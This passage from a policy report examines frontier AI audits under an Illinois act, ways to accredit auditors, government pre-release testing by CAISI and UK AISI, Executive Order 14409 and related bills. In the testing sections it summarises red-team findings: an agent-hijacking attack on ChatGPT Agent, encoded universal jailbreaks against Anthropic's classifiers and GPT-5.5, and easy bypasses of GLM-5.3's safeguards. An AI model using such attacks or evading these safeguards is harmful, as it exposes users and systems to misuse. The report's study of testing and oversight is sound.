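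Prairie first has to find a qualified auditor. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but names no authority to decide who has it. An accounting firm that once hired a single specialist might claim to qualify. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, points out in a Fortune article, *Schellman CEO* (2026), that technical evaluators understand models, assurance professionals understand internal controls, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Prairie hires an accounting firm, which brings in a specialist evaluator.

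The first Illinois audits would not need an enormous workforce. If ten companies each needed six people for four months, the total would be 20 person-years, and the field already has a few hundred full-time staff. Many people still worry that there are too few auditors. In 2024, NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, described a "substantial gap" between demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply of people ready to do the work. Independent auditors are harder to find, because most experienced organisations already work with the developers they would audit.

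The Act forbids either side from having a "financial interest" in the other but does not define the term. If Prairie's chosen specialist already gets 40% of its income from red-teaming Prairie's models, that might or might not count as a financial interest. The Act also doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing a framework it helped to write, which is one of the conflicts Desai warns about. The auditor must describe any conflicts in its report, and Prairie may not make the fee depend on the findings.

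The Act also leaves a gap in how to conduct the audit. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that in American accounting refers to the rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules help auditors plan the work, gather evidence and document it, but they do not cover how to check whether a test for dangerous abilities was any good.

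Suppose Prairie's framework promises an uplift study before every release, and the company runs one on biological weapons with 30 people in each group and finds no significant effect. A study that small can easily miss a real effect. The auditor can confirm that Prairie kept its promise and can recommend a larger study, but may have no finished guide to such studies or agreed minimum sample size to cite.

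The objection that audits become box-ticking is strongest here, because the Act lists the topics of a framework but sets few minimum standards for its contents. The auditor therefore largely measures each company against its own promises. If Prairie promises outside testing of every model and skips one, the auditor should report a deviation. A rival that promises only to consider outside testing passes if it considers it. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

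The Illinois audit would still catch some things that disclosure alone cannot. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the managers in charge have real authority. A company that publishes a strict framework and ignores it would be taking a serious risk. Requiring every framework to include a few specific commitments, such as outside testing of each new model, would remove much of the advantage companies gain by keeping their frameworks vague.

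Prairie's auditor also has to decide whether the company has "substantially complied" and which deviations are "material". If the company promises in its framework to monitor all internal use, but the logs show that it monitored only 96%, the missing 4% could be a technical glitch in an unimportant tool or work done by the company's most capable unreleased model. Financial auditors have decades of practice and case law to help them judge materiality, but AI auditors have almost none, so two of them could reasonably classify the same gap differently.

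Employees may not be protected for what they tell auditors in interviews, which is also the problem behind the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. The Act protects safety employees who report a serious danger to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to an outside auditor. A separate clause protects employees who disclose a violation of the Act in good faith, apparently to anyone. An employee who tells the auditor about a danger that does not violate the Act may therefore have no protection under it.

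The lead auditor signs the report in December. It must describe the methods, the evidence and the people involved. An accountant who signs a false report can lose a professional licence, but the specialist who did the technical work has no such licence.

Prairie then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send that copy to the agency and the Attorney General. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but it must explain why as far as it safely can. The Act does not require an independent check of the redactions, like the one METR did for Anthropic, and it gives state officials no express right to the full report. Requiring the auditor to confirm that the redactions hide no important bad news would improve the Act with little extra work.

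### Disclosure elsewhere

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers to disclose how they manage risk but not to let anyone check how they do so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows both laws' definitions, thresholds and structure. A company can therefore use much the same framework in all three states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification. The audit reports will be public, so customers in California and New York will benefit from them too.

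California nearly adopted such a rule first. Its *SB 1047* would have required an annual independent audit of compliance from 2026, in nearly the same words Illinois later used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting that it imposed strict rules based on a model's size without enough regard for whether the model was used in high-risk settings. The Illinois Act still covers models by size, but its duties are lighter.

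Developers can voluntarily follow the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which does not explicitly require audits of their evaluation procedures. Fortune reports that developers that follow the code have to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose "systemic risks". These evaluators check the model itself, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly checks the company, so a developer could pass one check and do badly in the other. An evaluator might find a dangerous ability without learning that managers had ignored an earlier warning about it, and a compliance auditor might read the warning but never test the model.

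### Four ways to approve auditors

The White House accord has the same gap as the Illinois Act. Desai complains that the accord asks for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different levels of rigour. The complaint is correct, though Schellman would gain from a rule favouring accredited firms. There are four main candidates for deciding who is fit to audit.

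| Who approves auditors | Who pays | Remedy for conflicts of interest | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oversight board like the one for accountants | A levy on audited companies | Inspects past audits and punishes bad ones; auditors may not sell most other services to clients | Needs an act of Congress and agreed standards to inspect against |
| A federal clearinghouse | An opt-in industry fee | The clearinghouse assigns the auditor | Companies can stay out |
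| A state that designates private verification organisations | Developers pay the verifiers, and auditors pay registration fees | Independence rules, with removal from the state's list | The company still chooses its auditor |
| Existing accreditation bodies, using ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers pay the accreditation body, and developers pay the certifiers | A firm may not certify a system it helped to design | Covers management procedures, not the model |

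The first would be an "auditor of auditors". After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board, which writes auditing standards, inspects a selection of each firm's audits and can fine or ban auditors. An AI version would give auditors a reason to be careful even when a client wants a quick audit. However, inspectors need the auditor's working papers, and Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor from taking notes or keeping copies, so there might be little left to review a year later. An AI board would therefore need to require developers to preserve the papers in a secure room.

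The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, help new ones enter the market and assign them to companies. This is separate from the clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreak reports. Assigning auditors addresses the main conflict of interest most directly. Suppose there are four accredited auditors and one is lenient. If companies can choose, they can all hire the lenient one every year. With random assignment, a company has a 25% chance of getting it in any year and less than a 2% chance of getting it three years in a row (0.25³).

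An opt-in fee weakens the proposal because the companies with most to hide can decline to join. Illinois legislators could make joining compulsory in practice by amending the Act to accept only auditors that the clearinghouse assigns. Politics could also affect who gets accredited. Garcia and Siegel Singh worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and a federal clearinghouse would be vulnerable to the same pressure. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. An administration that shared this hostility could deny accreditation to experienced evaluators, so the criteria should be public and evaluators should be able to appeal.

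California has chosen the third model, at least on paper. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws. The first gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations" (text in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their expertise, how they handle conflicts and how independent they are of the companies they assess. The organisations may charge market rates, provided the fee does not depend on the result. The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (summarised in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The state can investigate misconduct and remove auditors from the register. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the rules, and the state's accountancy board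 would investigate complaints about them.

Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls SB 813 a voluntary framework. California will therefore approve auditors without requiring audits. This would complement Illinois's audit requirement well, since Illinois does not approve auditors, but the dates don't match. Illinois's duty starts on the day California's criteria are due, and the register may open a year later.

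SB 813 also became less ambitious in the legislature. An earlier version would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law has working groups instead. An earlier draft also defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final text refers instead to a company's "internal controls, processes, or systems". This change makes the work easier for ordinary audit firms but increases the risk of box-ticking.

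Business groups opposed both laws. According to a Citizen Portal hearing summary, the California Chamber of Commerce called the register "premature" because there are no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance feared California-only rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the laws. The Chamber is right that registration alone proves little, and a state number on an advertisement could make a poor auditor look trustworthy. But standards are unlikely to appear if everyone waits for them, and SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable.

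Other states may follow. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing AI auditors, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill there in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). If several states license auditors without agreeing on common minimum criteria, auditors could apply wherever a licence is easiest to get.

The fourth model is the most readily available because a state could rely on the existing accreditation system without setting up a new authority. National accreditation bodies already check many kinds of certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify companies to the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The IAF, the accreditation bodies' international association, has also joined an AI consortium that the British accreditation body helped form. However, the certifiers review procedures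 and do not test models.

An accredited certification firm working with specialist evaluators, as Prairie's accounting firm does, is the most realistic choice for the first Illinois audits. The clearinghouse is the better model in the long run because it is the only one of the four that takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

### Who is liable when an audit is wrong

The Illinois Act sets penalties for developers but not for careless auditors. It doesn't protect auditors from lawsuits, and it leaves existing legal remedies in place, so victims of a disaster might sue the auditor for negligence.

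The threat of a lawsuit encourages careful work, and NTIA suggested that good third-party evaluation may depend partly on exposing auditors to liability. But liability could also drive auditors away from the systems that most need attention. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million, and the client's model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster, 10% of which a court makes the auditor pay. The expected loss is $100,000, which the fee can cover. If the risk is one in 100, the expected loss is $1 million, the whole fee. A sensible auditor would decline the riskier client or charge it far more.

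Few specialist evaluators could pay $100 million in any case. Once a possible judgment is large enough to bankrupt them, a larger one gives them no further reason to be careful. For auditors who follow agreed methods, legislators could cap damages at a multiple of the audit fee, require insurance up to the cap, and remove the cap for fraud or recklessness. The cap would work only once those methods existed, because a court could not otherwise tell who had followed them.

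An audit can also change the developer's liability. SB 813 came from Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). One early version would have given certified developers a defence against claims that their models had caused injury or property damage. A later version would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

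Dropping the legal shield was sensible. With a shield, a favourable report could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a developer, which would put great pressure on an auditor the developer had chosen and was paying. But dropping it also gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits. A limited legal benefit for audited companies would be easier to justify if a clearinghouse assigned the auditors.

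### Preparing for 2028

Accounting firms have begun to prepare for a related market, the certification of AI agents. Desai reports that the American accountants' professional body, the AICPA, has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer an assessment that combines a SOC 2 examination of a company's controls with certification of its AI agents to the AIUC-1 standard, including quarterly technical retests. The accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1 and will get full accreditation after a witness audit, in which the accreditor assesses the firm's work on an actual audit. Illinois has no comparable check on its auditors, though passing the AIUC-1 check would not prove that a firm could audit a frontier developer.

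Illinois's emergency management agency needs a form, an estimate of its costs and a channel for incident reports by 1 January 2027, when the first company filings are due. By 1 January 2029 it must report to the legislature and recommend any changes to the Act. That report would be a natural place to propose a body for approving auditors, but the first year of audits would already have passed.

Congress could override the state laws before any audit takes place. The software vendor Airia describes a draft federal bill that would set national safety rules for the most general models and leave later uses to the states. It would also require state-licensed verification organisations to audit large developers twice a year. Such a law could displace the Illinois audit while greatly increasing demand for auditors licensed under rules like California's. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*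 cites a bipartisan federal draft and recent moves by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as signs that independent verification is gaining support.

The Illinois Act lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state designates it as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least as strict as the state's, and those audits must cover incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit clause leaves out. The voluntary White House accord would almost certainly not qualify.

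This arrangement would prevent duplicate audits, but the Illinois audit requirement would still end if Congress overrode state law without replacing it. That possibility worsens the shortage of auditors, because a firm deciding in 2027 whether to hire ten specialists for Illinois work has to consider that Congress might abolish the requirement before the first contract begins.

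## Government testing before release

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, but the US government already tests some frontier models itself. CAISSI, a NIST centre formerly called CAISI, does most of the publicly known testing. It needs developers' consent because no law requires them to hand over a model.

### The voluntary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Later that year, the US institute and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute) tested two models before release, which UK AISI lists as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI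 signed three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The new agreements cover testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says that developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers use these versions to measure a model's full abilities, and the ordinary version to check whether the safeguards hold. The agreements also provide for joint research. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* argues that one-off tests are not enough and that testers and developers need to improve the methods together.

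CAISI publishes much less about American models than about Chinese ones. Since the joint tests of 2024, every report on a named model in NIST's list of CAISI updates has been about a Chinese model. American models appear in these reports mainly for comparison. Most of what the public knows about CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies.

### What the testers found in 2025

In September 2025, both companies described a round of testing by the American and British institutes. CyberScoop reported that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined these with an agent-hijacking attack. In some circumstances, the combination would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business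 day. The British institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports, which led to changes in the product and its filters.

Anthropic gave the two institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters tested in its bug bounties. The institutes found several ways to bypass them, including a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards to address that whole class of attack.

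These results are good evidence that government testers can find serious flaws a developer has missed. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary hacking with manipulation of the model, so a team that tested only the model would probably have missed it. But the companies chose what to report, and a reader can't tell how many findings they left out or decided not to fix.

Testers also need time to check fixes. In 2026, UK AISI's red-teamers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A testing agreement could avoid this by reserving a few days before release to retest the exact version customers will get.

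### The joint test of Kimi K3

The two institutes' latest published joint exercise tested a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot released it as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it open-weight, meaning anyone could download its weights, by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, while defenders still had time to prepare.

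One of the institutes' two tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for partial progress, such as making the program crash. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice. The strongest models did that on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

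The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven.

Kimi succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows that the model can do it but leaves a 95% interval for its success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network has no defenders, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small, weakly protected companies. The institutes also gave Kimi initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

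### How CAISI measures Chinese models

CAISI has published fuller assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both open-weight. CAISI (2026) describes the method in its report on DeepSeek. It uses the simplest form of the technique in NIST's AI 800-3, which estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

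CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460/400)), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

CAISI then finds the American model with the most similar ability and counts the months between the two releases. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 level with models only two months older.

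CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also reported weaker results than the developer did. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private software benchmark. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

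| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75% | 74% | 81% | 90% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 42% | 44% | 78% | 80% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 39% | 32% | 71% | 66% |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | Yes | 21% | Not tested | 41% | 57% |

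GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, narrowed the gap in hacking. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and check the result.

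CAISI's assessments have several strengths. It chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, so it could not drop those DeepSeek did well on. It ran DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' reported scores to rule out a faulty setup. For the mathematics tests, it also used Z.ai's recommended prompt, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10%.

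The headline figure in CAISI's DeepSeek assessment, "eight months behind", is less reliable than the individual scores. CAISI weights five subjects equally and divides each subject's weight among its benchmarks. One set of abstract puzzles therefore counted for about as much as three mathematics contests combined. DeepSeek scored 46% on the puzzles and at least 96% on each contest, so the headline figure would mislead a buyer who wanted a mathematics assistant.

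CAISI's mandate includes promoting American technology, so some critics may suspect it of making Chinese models look bad. Its estimate that GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking doesn't fit that suspicion well, because UK AISI's own tests put the gap at four to seven months.

CAISI's cost comparison is also limited because it counted only tasks that both models solved. On those tasks, DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most similar American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. A business pays for failed attempts too, so the model that is cheaper on solved tasks could be more expensive overall.

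The safeguards results for GLM-5.2 depend heavily on how the tester asks, and a report that covered only openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look strong. CAISI sent the model 30 such requests for help with hacking, and it refused most of them, even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

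A good test result is only limited evidence that an open-weight model will resist misuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore treats its figures as a lower limit on how easily people can misuse the model. It did not test Z.ai's own online service, which could have additional filters, so the results may be too pessimistic about that service.

### Executive Order 14409

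CAISI tests models under agreements with individual developers. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that sets up a second route led by the intelligence and security agencies. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the testing. The Pentagon acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

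The agencies first create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This definition depends on measured ability, whereas the Illinois Act's depends on computing power.

Under the text, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean either setting the threshold or deciding which models exceed it. The agencies must consult NIST, among other bodies, but the section does not mention CAISI, which already has agreements with five developers.

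Any threshold will misclassify some models close to it. Suppose a model crosses the threshold by solving at least half of 41 tasks. A model that solves such tasks 45% of the time would cross it by luck about one time in four. The agencies could reduce this problem by using more tasks or by testing borderline models twice, but outsiders don't know whether they do.

The next step is a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government then choose these partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

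The 30 days are counted back from the date the partners get the model, which may be well before its public release. If a developer planned to give a model to its partners on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The order doesn't specify how long the partners then have the model before general release.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that an unsigned draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 within 22 days of the model's release, and it produced a narrower assessment of Kimi K3 with the British in a week. This suggests that 30 days is enough for a set of benchmarks and some red-teaming, but too short for most uplift studies or a long search for hidden weaknesses.

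The section ends by stating that it must not be read as creating a mandatory licence or approval for new models. A developer can legally ignore the whole framework. TechTarget questions whether it will be voluntary in practice for companies that hold or want government contracts. The government can also pressure developers in other ways, as it did when it shut down access to Claude Fable 5 without any licensing rule.

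On 3 August, the White House said the framework was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the date when companies would start using the framework. In October, there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model or public list of criteria for trusted partners. The government does not appear to have announced which models it has tested under the framework or what it found, so outsiders can't judge whether the process has changed any release.

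### Arguments over the secret benchmark

A secret benchmark is harder to cheat because developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen, whether deliberately or by accident, or adjust it to score just below the threshold. Secrecy may also protect the country. A realistic test of state-level hacking could include flaws that nobody has fixed or techniques that the NSA uses itself, and publishing the test would help the attackers it is meant to guard against.

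CAISI's results partly support the first argument. GLM-5.2 was 4 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public science questions but 36 points behind on the private PortBench. But it was also 31 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so the Chinese models may simply be weaker at long tasks that require many correct steps. To isolate the effect of secrecy, CAISI would need to compare public and private tasks of the same kind and difficulty.

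Nobody outside the agencies can check a secret test. With a public benchmark, readers can at least spot inconsistencies. In early July, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, and two weeks later the joint assessment gave 24% without explaining the change. The difference is small and may come from the settings or from chance, but readers can see both numbers and run ExploitBench themselves. A similar error in a classified score could decide whether a model is covered, and only the agencies could find it.

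Classified scores don't help buyers either. A hospital choosing between two models can't use the scores to learn which is more vulnerable or more dangerous. If a model's "covered" label became public, it would show only that the model is good at hacking, not how well its safeguards work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects most to the concentration of power. As Liu reads the order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside technical expert can catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint independent assessors from its federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres work mainly for the government, already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. The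 agencies would still make the final decision.

This would cost little, since the centres already have the staff and the clearances, but it would only partly solve the problem of independence. The centres Liu names do much of their work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and they might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark is flawed. Also sending their assessments to the congressional intelligence committees would make unfavourable findings harder to hide.

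Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. This proposal is more clearly correct than the other, because criteria for partners reveal nothing about the benchmark. A security company that gets a model weeks before its rivals could find flaws and sell protection against them while the others wait. Without public criteria, a company that the government turns down can't tell whether it failed a reasonable test or lacked the right connections.

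The order's design is defensible. The NSA probably knows more than any other agency about what skilled hackers can do, so it is a natural choice to judge whether a model approaches their level. Developers are more likely to volunteer an unreleased model if they trust the agencies to keep its details secret. The agencies may also share their assessments with developers, which makes the process less secret to them than to everyone else. Mistakes do fairly little harm while the framework is voluntary, since wrongly designating a model delays its release by a few weeks at most.

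The last point is the strongest, but it applies only to models that the agencies wrongly designate. If they wrongly clear a dangerous model, the power grid operators and banks that need early warning won't get it.

The agencies could publish much more while keeping the tasks secret. CAISI does this with PortBench, describing the benchmark in general terms and publishing scores with margins of error. The NSA could disclose how many tasks its benchmark contains, how many attempts each model gets and how it scores them. It could also release old tasks once software companies have fixed the flaws they involve. Outsiders could then check at least the benchmark's design.

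CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so its questions passed through computers it did not control. The NSA can't safely send classified tasks that way. It would need to run the model weights on its own machines, which developers may resist, or use something like the secure enclaves that OpenMined is developing with CAISI.

### Money

CAISI's budget is about $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress, a science and technology policy think tank, has estimated that the centre needs $84 million.

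Private audit prices give a rough check on that estimate. An audit at the third of the four proposed assurance levels costs several million dollars a year for one company. At $3 million each, audits of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI would use up its whole budget.

The comparison leaves out spending by other agencies. The NSA has its own staff and computers for the classified tests, and their cost isn't public. But that spending does little for civilian testing, because nobody outside the government can use the results. A larger budget for CAISI would help most with its public work, for instance by letting it test American models as thoroughly as Chinese ones and publish the results.

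Even a well-funded centre would have trouble competing with developers for staff, so it may need to pay more than normal government salaries.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to replace voluntary testing with legal duties, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news site Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits would continue.

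| Proposal | What it would change in testing | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan, revised version) | A federal regulator could evaluate models and block dangerous ones | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | A slow regulator would delay every release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

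The MONITOR Act differs most from the executive order because it would create the kind of approval that the order rules out. It would also need far more testers. If ten companies each released a model every two months, the regulator would have to make 60 decisions a year. CAISI spent 22 days on GLM-5.2. At that pace, one team could finish about 16 models a year, so the regulator would need at least four teams working without a break.

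The SAFE AI Act would require developers to host evaluators permanently, in an arrangement similar to a pilot in which OpenAI has let outside assessors work on its premises. Evaluators inside a company could follow a model throughout training instead of rushing to test it in the last few weeks. The draft would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would take effect around July 2028, six months after Illinois's audit requirement begins.

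If the government could block a release, the quality of its tests would matter much more. At present, a mistaken result may delay a developer by a few weeks or bring some bad publicity. Under any of the three proposals, it could keep a product off the market, and the developer would probably sue. The regulator would then have to defend its threshold and method before a judge, which is difficult when the developer's lawyers are not allowed to see the benchmark. Congress could let security-cleared experts examine the classified tests on the developer's behalf, or require the regulator to base its decisions on tests that it can disclose.

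Any of these proposals that lawmakers have introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

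## Federal procurement as a way to require testing

Congress has not made testing compulsory, but the government can refuse to buy untested models. Federal contracts total more than $760 billion a year, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AI made up only $3.3 billion of that in 2022, or about 0.4%, so the government has less buying power over AI developers than the total suggests.

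### How a purchasing rule becomes a testing rule

A testing requirement often starts as a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The memo binds only agencies, so to reach companies, officials turn it into a standard contract clause in the government-wide acquisition regulations or in one agency's own rules. A contracting officer, who can sign for the government, then puts the clause into a solicitation, the document that invites vendors to make offers, and vendors reply with prices and evidence. The agency checks the winning product before accepting it, monitors it during the contract, and can end the contract if the product fails.

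| Step | Where testing could enter |
|---|---|
| Budget office memo | Names the uses of AI that need a red-team report or an audit |
| Regulation or clause | Gives the government a right to test, fixes the format of test reports, and requires a safe harbour for outside researchers |
| Solicitation | Asks for a red-team report on the exact version offered, and gives credit for a working bug bounty |
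| Evidence from the vendor | The agency reruns some of the reported tests and checks who carried out any audit, and with what access |
| Acceptance | The agency red-teams the product in its own configuration before paying |
| Monitoring | The vendor passes on serious bounty reports, renews its audit and allows a retest after each update |
| Termination | The contract lists a failed retest or an unrepaired flaw as grounds for ending it |

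A requirement can become less effective at any of these steps. Suppose a department wants an assistant that reads disability claimants' medical files, and its solicitation asks vendors to describe their red-teaming. One vendor might send results for its chat service with safeguards on, and another for its browser agent with safeguards off. The department would learn more by asking each vendor for attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with hostile instructions hidden in documents like the ones its staff will upload. It would also need to decide beforehand which rates it will accept, since vendors have little reason to spend money on testing if they will be paid regardless of the results.

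### What the White House memos require

The main rules for civilian agencies come from two memos that OMB issued on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. In a statement announcing the memos, Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office blamed bureaucracy and outdated procurement for agencies' slow adoption of AI (White House, 2025).

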